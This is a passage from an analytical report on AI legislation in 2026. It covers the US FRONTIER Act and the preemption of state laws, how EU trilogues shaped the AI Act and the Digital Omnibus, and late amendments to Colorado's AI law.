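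They introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, keeping mainly the parts that concern the Commerce Department. The preemption clause had changed a great deal. The House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, or incident reporting. The table shows how the 2025 House text and both 2026 texts would apply to four kinds of state law.

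| State law | House moratorium, May 2025 | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish plans for catastrophic risks | Blocked for 10 years | Blocked for 3 years | Blocked, with no end date |
| Developers must summarise their training data | Blocked for 10 years | Blocked for 3 years | Allowed, unless the disclosure concerns catastrophic risk |
| Landlords must explain AI tenant scores | Blocked for 10 years | Allowed | Allowed |
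| Nobody may commit fraud, with or without AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The consultation changed the text. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption went too far but supported the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. That release naturally presents the process at its best. A second release, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, collects praise from about a dozen commentators, but several still wanted changes. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the main federal rules, but its preemption clause has no delayed start.

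Between the June draft and the July bill, the clause in the first row of the table became narrower but also lost its three-year limit. The July bill is therefore harsher than the June draft for a state whose main AI law covers catastrophic risk.

The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Those duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for preemption the bill defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company whose largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the bill, and as the clause is worded, no state could require it to disclose its catastrophic risks. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its headings refer to "frontier AI". The gap matters because, by Anthropic's own account, a leading model can fall below the threshold. The bill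 lets officials raise the threshold but apparently not lower it.

The word "new" is also doubtful. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at three existing laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But "new" could be read as protecting laws already in force. The definition of a frontier developer contains a clearer error, a reference to "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. Since l is the twelfth letter and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model, this looks like a conversion error.

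The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a major power that the June draft lacked. Commenters on the draft could not have examined that section, but committees still could. Witnesses at a hearing or members at a markup can settle all of these points, which are visible now only because the sponsors published their text early.

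### Where preemption stood in early December 2026

Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. According to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026), published later that month, only one AI measure, on electricity costs, had a plausible chance before the November elections.

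That left the year-end bills. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for fiscal 2027 by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers had proposed AI amendments. Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed one for the Senate bill, S. 4784, which is printed in the Congressional Record, but it is about sharing information on AI security risks, not preemption.

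It is unconfirmed whether any version of the defence bill or the year-end spending bills contains AI preemption. The quickest way to check is to search each new text for "political subdivision" close to "artificial intelligence", since the 2025 moratorium and both 2026 texts use those words. A funding condition might be worded differently, so it is also worth searching for the broadband programme. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and lawmakers tend to add provisions late when facing such a deadline.

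### The argument over a national rule

Supporters of preemption point out that companies build an AI model once and sell it everywhere. If California requires a safety test, that test also shapes the model people use in Texas, where nobody voted for the requirement. Fifty sets of rules would also cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that a "patchwork" of state laws could leave America behind China while doing little for consumers. State laws on advanced models are fairly similar so far, since New York and Illinois followed California's approach, but later states are free to diverge.

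Supporters of a pause on state AI laws also have a serious argument for using whatever bill is available. A separate bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress had spent years discussing AI while states wrote laws. A pause would at least stop the rules from multiplying in the meantime. There was also a precedent from 1998, when Congress put a three-year moratorium on new internet taxes into a spending package. Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

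Both sides can use the precedent. Both chambers had passed versions of the tax moratorium as separate bills before Congress added it to the package, so it had received scrutiny that the AI moratorium did not. It also covered one narrow subject. Its history suggests that a temporary ban on state action may become permanent.

Opponents objected to the substance of the moratorium. Ten years is a long time in AI. OpenAI, for example, did not exist in May 2015, a decade before the proposal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and favours a national standard, called the moratorium too blunt. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, thought even the three-year version in the June draft would be a "generational mistake", because it would turn the minimum that states now require into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect at least as much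 as it preempts. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing that test than the 2025 moratorium, which failed it completely.

Supporters of the moratorium expected it to give Congress time to write a national law. Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests it would make such a law less likely, because it changes what happens if Congress does nothing. Under a moratorium, companies that disliked regulation would get ten years without state rules, so they would have little reason to accept a federal law. Without a moratorium, state laws keep multiplying, which gives the same companies a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules. The June draft offered that trade 11 months after the moratorium failed. One case can't prove the model right, but this one fits it better than it fits the supporters' prediction.

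On procedure, opponents complained that reconciliation let one party settle a question that wasn't really about the budget, without a hearing on the text. Obernolte and Trahan later accepted part of this complaint. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their view that policy on a technology like AI can last only "if it's written by both parties".

### Why the moratorium failed

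The Byrd rule would probably have stopped the House's version of the moratorium, but Cruz found a form that the parliamentarian accepted. The Senate rule that let senators force a separate vote on the moratorium mattered more. House members had voted on the whole bill at once, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium would have had to reject the tax cuts too. In the Senate, Blackburn could vote against the moratorium and for the bill on the same day.

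Publicity alone had less effect than the outcome suggests. The attorneys general published their letter six days before the House vote, and the House passed the moratorium anyway. The 40 days between the House and Senate votes mattered more, because they gave Republican opponents time to discover the clause and organize against it. Greene promised to vote against the bill if it returned to the House with the moratorium, a serious threat given the narrow House margin. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium.

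The Medicaid cuts in the same bill help to separate the effect of publicity from that of disagreement within the majority. They received far more coverage than the moratorium, and every Democrat opposed them, but they became law because enough Republicans supported them. Publicity stopped the moratorium only because it reached Republicans who already had reasons to object, such as a state law they wanted to keep. The defence bill also suggests that disagreement within the majority mattered. There was no separate vote that time, but preemption needed Democratic support to pass, and Republicans could not even agree to ask for it.

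## Closed negotiations and rapid revision of the EU AI Act

US senators voted separately on the AI moratorium, so they could delete it and keep the rest of the budget bill. Members of the European Parliament usually vote once on a text that a few negotiators have already agreed with the Council, so removing one clause means reopening the whole law. Negotiators settled the most disputed parts of the EU's AI Act this way in December 2023. In 2026 they used the same method to revise the act, before most of its rules had started to apply.

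### From mandate to final vote

The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. Rugge (2025), in *A Historical Reconstruction*, traces them to 1975, when the three institutions set up a committee to discuss laws with a large effect on the budget. Members of the Parliament, which could then do little more than advise on legislation, pushed for the committee. Rugge finds that the Parliament gained most as such meetings spread, which is hard to reconcile with the common complaint that trilogues bypass the Parliament.

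The Council's negotiating mandate for the AI Act was its general approach of 6 December 2022, and the Parliament's was the text it adopted on 14 June 2023. The first trilogue took place immediately after the Parliament's vote. There, the politicians stated their priorities and told their staff to start work on the entire proposal.

The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a 25 September note from the Council presidency to national ambassadors, reports that staff had held ten technical meetings since the second trilogue in July, going through the four-column table row by row. Green rows had provisional agreement, yellow rows still needed a final check by the Parliament, and red rows awaited a political decision. In one green row, the Commission had proposed that developers of high-risk AI update their risk management regularly. The Parliament had added "review", the Council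 had added that the process should be "planned", and the fourth column included both words. Many rows contain similarly small changes, which fits the small share of new vocabulary that trilogues add on average.

Other rows change who the law covers. The Council's mandate exempted micro and small firms from the high-risk rules on AI that scores borrowers or prices life and health insurance. The presidency asked ambassadors to give up the exemption, partly because the harm to a rejected borrower does not depend on the lender's size. The note includes this reason, which is a good one, but the Council restricted the note's circulation, so small lenders could not respond. The ambassadors had four days before the meeting where the presidency planned to seek their agreement.

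A political deal is provisional and often unfinished. Staff write out what the politicians agreed, and the ambassadors approve the result. The presidency then writes to the Parliament promising that the Council will accept the text if the Parliament adopts it unchanged. The responsible committees and the full Parliament vote. In the full Parliament, a political group can ask for votes on individual amendments, but a majority has to agree. Lawyers check that the language versions match, and the Council adopts the act.

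Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023. The public first saw the full text in leaked copies on 22 January 2024, and the Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46. Outsiders therefore had about seven weeks to study the law before the vote and almost no chance of changing it.

### What the 2021 assessment covered

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 with an impact assessment that compared approaches ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI, and favoured binding rules for risky uses. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment/Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* gave the assessment a positive verdict on its second submission. The American moratorium had nothing comparable. But lawmakers then negotiated the act for more than two and a half years, and some of its most important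 provisions took shape long after the assessment.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | No specific duties | Some high-risk duties for general-purpose systems, with details to follow | Duties for all "foundation models" | Basic duties for most models; more for those presenting "systemic risk" |
| Exemption for listed high-risk uses | None | If the AI's output is "purely accessory" to a decision | If there is no significant risk, after notice to an authority | If the provider finds that one of four conditions applies |
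| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned outright | Banned, with three exceptions and stricter conditions |

### The 10²⁵ threshold

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) called AI "an emerging general-purpose technology", but the assessment sorted AI by use, and the proposal regulated particular uses, such as choosing job applicants. The assessment did not consider duties for a company that builds a model before anyone has decided how to use it.

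The Council added general-purpose systems to its draft of the Act in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Six months later, the Parliament went further and proposed duties for every foundation model, meaning a large model that other products can build on. Neither draft contained a compute threshold.

The idea of heavier duties for only the most powerful models gained support at the trilogue of 24 October 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (2023). France, Germany and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. A compromise in a Council of the EU note of 28 November used thresholds for training compute and the number of business users.

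The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, kept only the compute threshold. Under the proposal, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. The draft shows signs of haste. Some sentences were still in square brackets, and one criterion referred to itself, probably because someone had deleted the criterion next to it. The last trilogue opened at 3 p.m. on 6 December, and Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules on models by 1 p.m. the next day.

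Two days later, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high. As far as he knew, it covered only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models. He was right that it covered few models then, but by April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded it, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning. Anyone setting the threshold needed a forecast of how fast training compute would grow, and could have sought one through a consultation.

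The negotiators provided ways to correct for a badly chosen threshold. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold later without a new law. These safeguards make a bad threshold much less harmful than it would be in a law without them. The threshold still counts as late and unexamined, because it was in neither mandate and there is no public sign that outside experts examined it before the deal.

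Drafting after the deal changed the duties again. Hacker's summary and the Parliament's announcement both included a duty to report energy use for models with systemic risk. The enacted text omits this from the duties for those models and instead lists energy use in an annex, among the facts that providers of general-purpose models must document and show to officials on request. The requirement therefore covers more companies but is weaker for the largest ones.

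### The Article 6(3) exemption

Under the 2021 proposal, AI was high-risk if its purpose was on a list, which included hiring, credit scoring and policing. The impact assessment estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It did not cover a rule that would let a company take its own product off the list.

Both mandates contained such a rule, so the idea was public by June 2023. The Parliament's version required a company to notify an authority, which then had three months to object. By September the negotiators were working on a version without that waiting period. The company would apply three criteria itself, record its reasoning and enter the product in a public database, and authorities could make random checks. According to the presidency's note, the Parliament's negotiators wanted even looser criteria.

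In an October opinion that reached the press, the Parliament's own lawyers objected that the criteria gave companies too much discretion and created legal uncertainty. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) reported that negotiators nevertheless agreed on the classification rules on 24 October. The final Article 6(3) has four conditions for exemption, such as performing a "narrow procedural task", but any listed system that profiles people remains high-risk. A program that converts job applications into a standard format could therefore be exempt, while one that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not.

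The exemption was an early idea, although its wording came late. The lawyers examined it as experts, but the Parliament had not meant the public to read their opinion. No official estimate showed how many products would be exempt, so the database entry was important as a way for outsiders to count them.

### Biometric identification

Live facial recognition by police received the most early scrutiny of the three. The consultation before the proposal asked about it. Respondents disagreed about a complete ban, but an overwhelming majority wanted new rules, according to the European Law Blog's *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (2021). Several governments, including those of France and Denmark, argued that security could justify its use under strict conditions. The Commission proposed a ban with exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and pursuing suspects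 in serious cases.

The arguments were familiar by the autumn of 2023, but the negotiators left the rules on law enforcement until the end. They barely discussed them on 24 October. The presidency circulated a text on law enforcement to ambassadors on 24 November, two weeks before the deal, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations enter critical stretch* (2023).

The final exceptions resemble those in the 2021 proposal, with tighter limits. The proposal let police look for suspects in 32 categories of crime carrying a maximum sentence of at least three years. The act allows 16 categories and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. These late changes adjusted a scheme that people had debated for years.

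A less noticed change loosened the limits on police searches of recorded footage. When the Parliament announced the deal on 9 December, it said police could use such searches only to find people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The enacted text requires a link to "a criminal offence". The announced rule would have barred police from searching stored video for a suspected shoplifter, but the act does not rule this out. Some members of the Parliament protested when the text leaked in January, but by then their only remedy was to vote against the whole act.

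### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties for high-risk AI due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, and the standards were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules and make about a dozen other changes. One of these would have abolished the registration duty for products that companies exempt under Article 6(3).

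The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, according to its explanatory memorandum, the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to compare. A staff working document set out the reasoning and the expected savings. The Commission had also consulted widely before writing the proposal. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew 513, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey.

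The debate that followed contradicts the claim that there were no options. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, describes at least three ways to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted a date that depended on the standards, a technology trade association wanted fixed dates, and telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. Niestadt also notes that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

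The Commission partly relied on its 2021 assessment, but conceded in its staff document that the assessment might have underestimated several compliance costs. The consultations could not test the proposal itself because nobody outside the Commission had seen it. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the civil liberties group ECNL, adds that the Commission invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings and had not yet set up the advisory forum that the AI Act provides for.

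The proposal moved quickly once it was public. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March. Trilogues began the same day, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The negotiators reached a deal six weeks later, in the early hours of 7 May. The original AI Act had taken almost six months from first trilogue to deal.

Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that ambassadors confirmed the text on 13 May and authorised the usual letter to the Parliament. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, on 16 June. Ministers adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting on employment, social policy and health, because any group of ministers can give formal approval at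 that stage. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

| Provision | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
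| Ban on "nudifier" apps | Absent | Included | Included | Included, in more detail |
| Registering self-exempted products | Abolished | Simplified | Simplified | Simplified |
| Staff knowledge of AI | No binding duty on companies | As proposed | Companies must support it | Companies must support it |
| Marking AI-generated content, for generators already on sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

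### The postponed high-risk rules

The delay was disputed from the start. Business groups had asked for it during the consultation, while campaign groups and citizens had opposed it. The date finally set for stand-alone systems was already in the proposal as the latest possible date, so anyone following the legislation could have known it was possible.

Parliament and the Council made one important change to the proposal, removing the link between the rules' start date and the readiness of the standards. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, its proposal would have applied the rules for stand-alone systems from 1 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027, however early the standards are ready. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but people subject to these systems may wait five months longer for the rules to apply.

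For some systems, the delay may be permanent. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company that has placed just one unit of a model on the market by then can keep selling identical units. ECNL expects companies to rush out products that do not comply. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore escape most of the rules for years, although developers who update their products often will benefit less from the exemption.

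### The ban on nudifier apps

The November proposal did not mention nudifiers, tools that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Around the turn of the year, users of X had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produce sexualised images of real people. In March, both the Council and the Parliament included a ban on nudifiers in their mandates, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to that scandal. The ban also covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The final deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

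*AI Omnibus deal* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, complains that lawmakers added the new prohibitions "at the last minute". The dates only partly support this. The prohibitions were public 55 days before the deal, and both institutions had adopted a version before the trilogues began. But they were proposed after every consultation had closed, and nobody had assessed their effects. EDRi accepts that the harm they target is severe, but objects that lawmakers could have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

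The details of the ban deserve more attention than the ban itself, which few people opposed. It covers apps made to produce such images. It also covers any system whose design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, unless the provider has taken reasonable safety measures. A company that sells an image generator to advertisers could break the law if customers can easily use it to undress people in photographs. According to Cuatrecasas, the final text describes these conditions in more detail than either mandate did.

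This seems a sensible way to cover general-purpose tools, but it depends on technical judgements, such as whether a banned image counts as reproducible if a generator produces it once in 5,000 attempts. Engineers who test image models could have helped to answer that question before the vote. Regulators and courts must now answer it.

### What the negotiators corrected

Publishing the proposal allowed experts to comment on it, and lawmakers took much of their advice. In a joint opinion early in 2026, the EU's data protection authorities opposed abolishing the registration duty, opposed the change on staff knowledge of AI, and asked for strict limits on using sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect bias. The final law moves towards their position on all three points. It allows such use of sensitive data only where "strictly necessary", a standard that the Commission had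 wanted to relax.

The registration duty survived in weaker form. Companies must still register products that they exempt from the high-risk rules, but ECNL notes that the entry no longer has to give the reason for the exemption or the countries where the product is used. Researchers can therefore count the exemptions but will struggle to judge whether they are justified.

The correction to the duty on staff knowledge of AI also makes the Commission's savings estimate a poor guide to the final law. The Commission estimated total savings of up to €429.5 million a year, of which €222.75 million came from removing that duty. Lawmakers kept a milder version, so more than half of the largest estimate rested on a change they did not fully make.

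Other results first appeared in the closed talks, including the new date for marking AI-generated content, which was in neither mandate. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the Council's press release, wrongly describes the grace period for marking as three months, when it runs for four, from August to December.

The change for machinery matters more. The original proposal amended two EU regulations, and the negotiators added a third, the one on machinery. They exempted AI in machines from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent safety rules under machinery law. This was a compromise, because the Parliament had wanted to do the same for a much wider range of products. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory may also monitor workers or set their pace. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which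 carries the Parliament's announcement, promises an equivalent level of health and safety, but that does not answer EDRi's objection.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals. The finding appears in *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), published on 25 November 2025. The three complaints concerned farm policy, migrant smuggling and "Omnibus I", an earlier package whose disputed part dealt with companies' duties to check their supply chains. The finding does not cover the AI omnibus, which came out six days before the recommendation.

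In those cases the Commission had skipped impact assessments because it considered the proposals urgent, though it had no clear definition of "urgent". It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on Omnibus I. It published the evidence for the farm proposal seven months after lawmakers had adopted that proposal. The Commission replied that its rules on preparing laws are not legally binding and allow exceptions.

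The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases on 23 June 2026. The Commission had promised to keep better records and had listed factors that could make a proposal urgent, including "political context". The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that phrase too vague and did not yet judge whether the promises would work.

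Two of her points bear on the AI omnibus, although she did not investigate it. She doubted that a call for evidence, which is the kind of consultation the AI omnibus had, is enough, because it comes before the Commission has worked out its preferred options. She also noted that the Commission now plans to distinguish major laws from "targeted initiatives", which leave a law's objectives largely intact, and may apply its rules to them differently. The Commission would probably have classed the AI omnibus as a targeted initiative.

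Her main recommendation, a strict definition of urgency, would have made less difference. The Commission justified the missing assessment by calling the changes technical rather than urgent, so the definition would not have applied to this proposal. The Commission did send lawmakers the staff document within a day of the proposal, a great improvement on the farm case.

### Did the August deadline reduce scrutiny?

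If the omnibus had failed, the high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August 2026 without the standards that companies needed. This made the omnibus close to a must-pass bill. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fall-back was bad enough that lawmakers who wanted the delay would accept many other provisions to get it. The Commission could not exploit this alone, since Parliament and the Council could both rewrite its text. Everyone was under pressure to pass the bill, which helped supporters of the nudifier ban as much as supporters of the machinery change.

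The deadline shortened the time for advice. The European Parliament's resolution gives the dates of the official opinions. The European Economic and Social Committee adopted its opinion on 18 March, the day the Parliament's committees voted. The European Central Bank's opinion came on 15 April, after both negotiating mandates were set, and the Committee of the Regions adopted its own on 7 May, the day of the deal. Some of this advice could still have influenced the negotiators, but it all came too late to shape the mandates in the ordinary way.

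The deadline did most harm to provisions added in March or later, when there was no time left to consult on them. The harm to provisions in the November proposal was limited because experts had almost four months to comment before the mandates, and their comments influenced the registration duty and the rules on sensitive data.

Lawmakers could have dealt with the date separately, as they had a year earlier with the sustainability rules in Omnibus I. In that case, they passed a short law to "stop the clock" in under two months and negotiated the rest afterwards. Splitting the AI omnibus might have delayed the nudifier ban, and more people would have had fake nudes made of them in the meantime. The machinery change was less urgent, because under the original AI Act the high-risk rules for AI built into products such as machines were not due to apply until August 2027.

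## Session deadlines and amendments after passage in US states

EU lawmakers revised the AI Act in 2026 under a deadline they had written into it. US state legislators face a deadline every year, when the session ends. Colorado, California and New York have each enacted a major AI law since 2024. In each law, some of the most important wording dates from the last days of a session or from negotiations after the final vote.

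### How the calendar produces late text

Colorado's constitution limits the regular session to 120 days, which end in early May. California's legislature must pass its bills by 31 August in even-numbered years and by mid-September in odd-numbered ones. New York's legislature has no fixed closing date, but its leaders plan to finish in June.

If a bill has not passed by the end of a Colorado session, it fails and its sponsor has to start again the following January. Opponents can therefore defeat a bill by delaying it, and sponsors concede more as the deadline approaches, as impatient members do in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

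Sponsors often make these concessions through a bill-replacement amendment, which replaces the bill's whole text. Colorado's drafters begin one with the instruction to "strike everything below the enacting clause", the formal line that opens every bill. Californians call this "gut and amend" when the new text deals with a different subject. The bill keeps its number and its place in the process, so the new text can reach a final vote without repeating the stages that the old text completed.

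In June 2018, California legislators put a consumer privacy law into a stalled bill on internet providers, and the governor signed it a week later. The legislators hurried because the backers of a stricter ballot measure had promised to withdraw it if the bill became law in time. The legislature then had to pass a set of corrections before the end of August.

Replacing a bill's whole text can be a sensible way to make many small changes at once, but it makes those changes hard to check. An ordinary amendment identifies the words added and removed, while a replacement presents every line as new, so a reader has to compare the two versions to find out what changed.

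Governors also prompt late changes. They cannot edit an ordinary bill, but they can threaten to veto it, and the legislature has often adjourned by the time they decide, so sponsors have good reason to bargain with them. This bargaining tends to happen before the final vote in California and often happens after it in New York. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI bill and then asked for changes.

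### Four weeks in Colorado

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024, 28 days before the session ended. MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill* notes that the text mirrored an earlier Connecticut proposal from Senator James Maroney, and that the two senators had led a multi-state working group on AI the year before. The bill mainly concerned "high-risk" AI, which helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. It would require developers of these systems, and businesses that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

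The Colorado General Assembly's history of the bill, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists nine adopted amendments, all dated between 24 April and 8 May. At least two replaced the entire text. The table compares the bill as introduced, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), with these two replacements, *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L.001* (2024) and *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L.003* (2024).

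| | Introduced, 10 April | Senate committee, 24 April | Senate floor, 2 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 July 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 February 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | Covered | Covered | Separate duties removed |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Covered | Covered | Removed |
| Sentencing and parole | Covered as "a criminal justice remedy" | Named explicitly | Removed |
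| High-risk AI | Built and marketed for important decisions | Used for important decisions | Used for important decisions |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general only |

Critics focused on the changes of 2 May. TCAI's *Is this bill worth signing?* (2024), from a group that campaigns for AI transparency, blamed lobbying by large AI companies for the loss of the transparency duties and noted that removing Colorado's 22 district attorneys cut the number of possible enforcers from 23 to one. Removing criminal justice from the bill could matter just as much to the people affected. Eight days earlier, the Senate committee had specified that the bill covered sentencing, parole and release decisions.

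The change to the definition of "high-risk", by contrast, made the bill broader. Under the introduced bill, a general chatbot that a large retailer used to rank job applicants would probably not have been high-risk, because nobody had built or marketed it for hiring. Under the text of 24 April, that use made it high-risk. The amended bill therefore covered many businesses that had never bought a specialised AI product, but it no longer had rules for the companies that make general-purpose models.

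None of these changes is strictly late, because a House committee took testimony on Saturday 4 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses at that hearing, only one of whom supported the bill as it stood. Eleven, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the state bankers' association and the governor's own technology office, wanted amendments. A union federation and the Denver chamber of commerce opposed the bill. But the witnesses had only two days to study a 19-page replacement, and the summary records their positions without their arguments. It is therefore good evidence that experts looked at the bill, but it shows little about what they found.

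After the last witnesses finished, the committee took up two more amendments and adopted both within six minutes. The full House adopted four more on 7 and 8 May. All six were late by any definition. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists official cost estimates from 15 April and 4 May but none for the House floor amendments. On 8 May, the last day of the session, the House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22, and the Senate accepted the House's changes and passed it again by 28 to 7.

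### A repair in the last week

One late change corrected an error that an earlier rewrite had probably introduced. The original bill gave companies a defence if they discovered a violation themselves, followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk and fixed the problem within 60 days. The 2 May replacement left out the requirement to fix the problem within 60 days. A bank could have discovered that its lending software discriminated against older applicants, done nothing and still claimed the defence, as long as it otherwise followed the framework.

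The committee version of 4 May, printed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), restored the condition by requiring a company to discover "and cure" the violation. It differs from the text of 2 May in other ways that matter:

- A rejected applicant who asked for human review no longer had to prove that the AI had made a material error.
- "Algorithmic discrimination" now meant that using a system "results in" unlawful treatment or impact. Previously it was enough for a system to materially increase the risk.
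- Companies could no longer withhold information simply by calling it confidential or proprietary, although they could still protect trade secrets.

The second change helped companies, and the others helped consumers. Some of these changes may come from an amendment the Senate adopted on 3 May, the day before the hearing. Either way, just counting the final week's amendments would not reveal that they strengthened some parts of the bill and weakened others.

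### Two years of revision

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 and published a statement of his "reservations". He worried that complex rules would hold back AI companies in the state. He also objected that the law covered discriminatory results even when nobody intended them. He asked legislators to revisit it in 2025, before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

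His objection about intent concerned the bill as introduced, not a late change. That version already applied to any unlawful "differential treatment or impact" and required the risk programmes and impact assessments that businesses found burdensome. A few more days between the last amendment and the vote would have helped people check the wording, but would not have settled this disagreement, because both sides understood the policy and wanted different things.

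The legislature had given itself 20 months before the law was due to take effect. A state task force collected proposals and reported in February 2025, but its members still disagreed on the hardest points. In late April, close to the end of another session, Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced SB 318, which would have removed the duty of reasonable care, among other changes. The Senate rejected it on 5 May, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) reports.

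In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly to close a gap in the state budget, and put the AI law on its agenda. Rodriguez introduced a new version of the law, but a deal between its supporters and opponents fell apart. Legislators then used a bill-replacement amendment to reduce his bill to a single change, moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The change came very late but was easy to examine, because it was simple and left the disputed duties alone. It also recreated the same problem, because the new date fell soon after the end of the 2026 session.

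By then the law also faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The state's attorney general had agreed to the suspension, as News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* reports.

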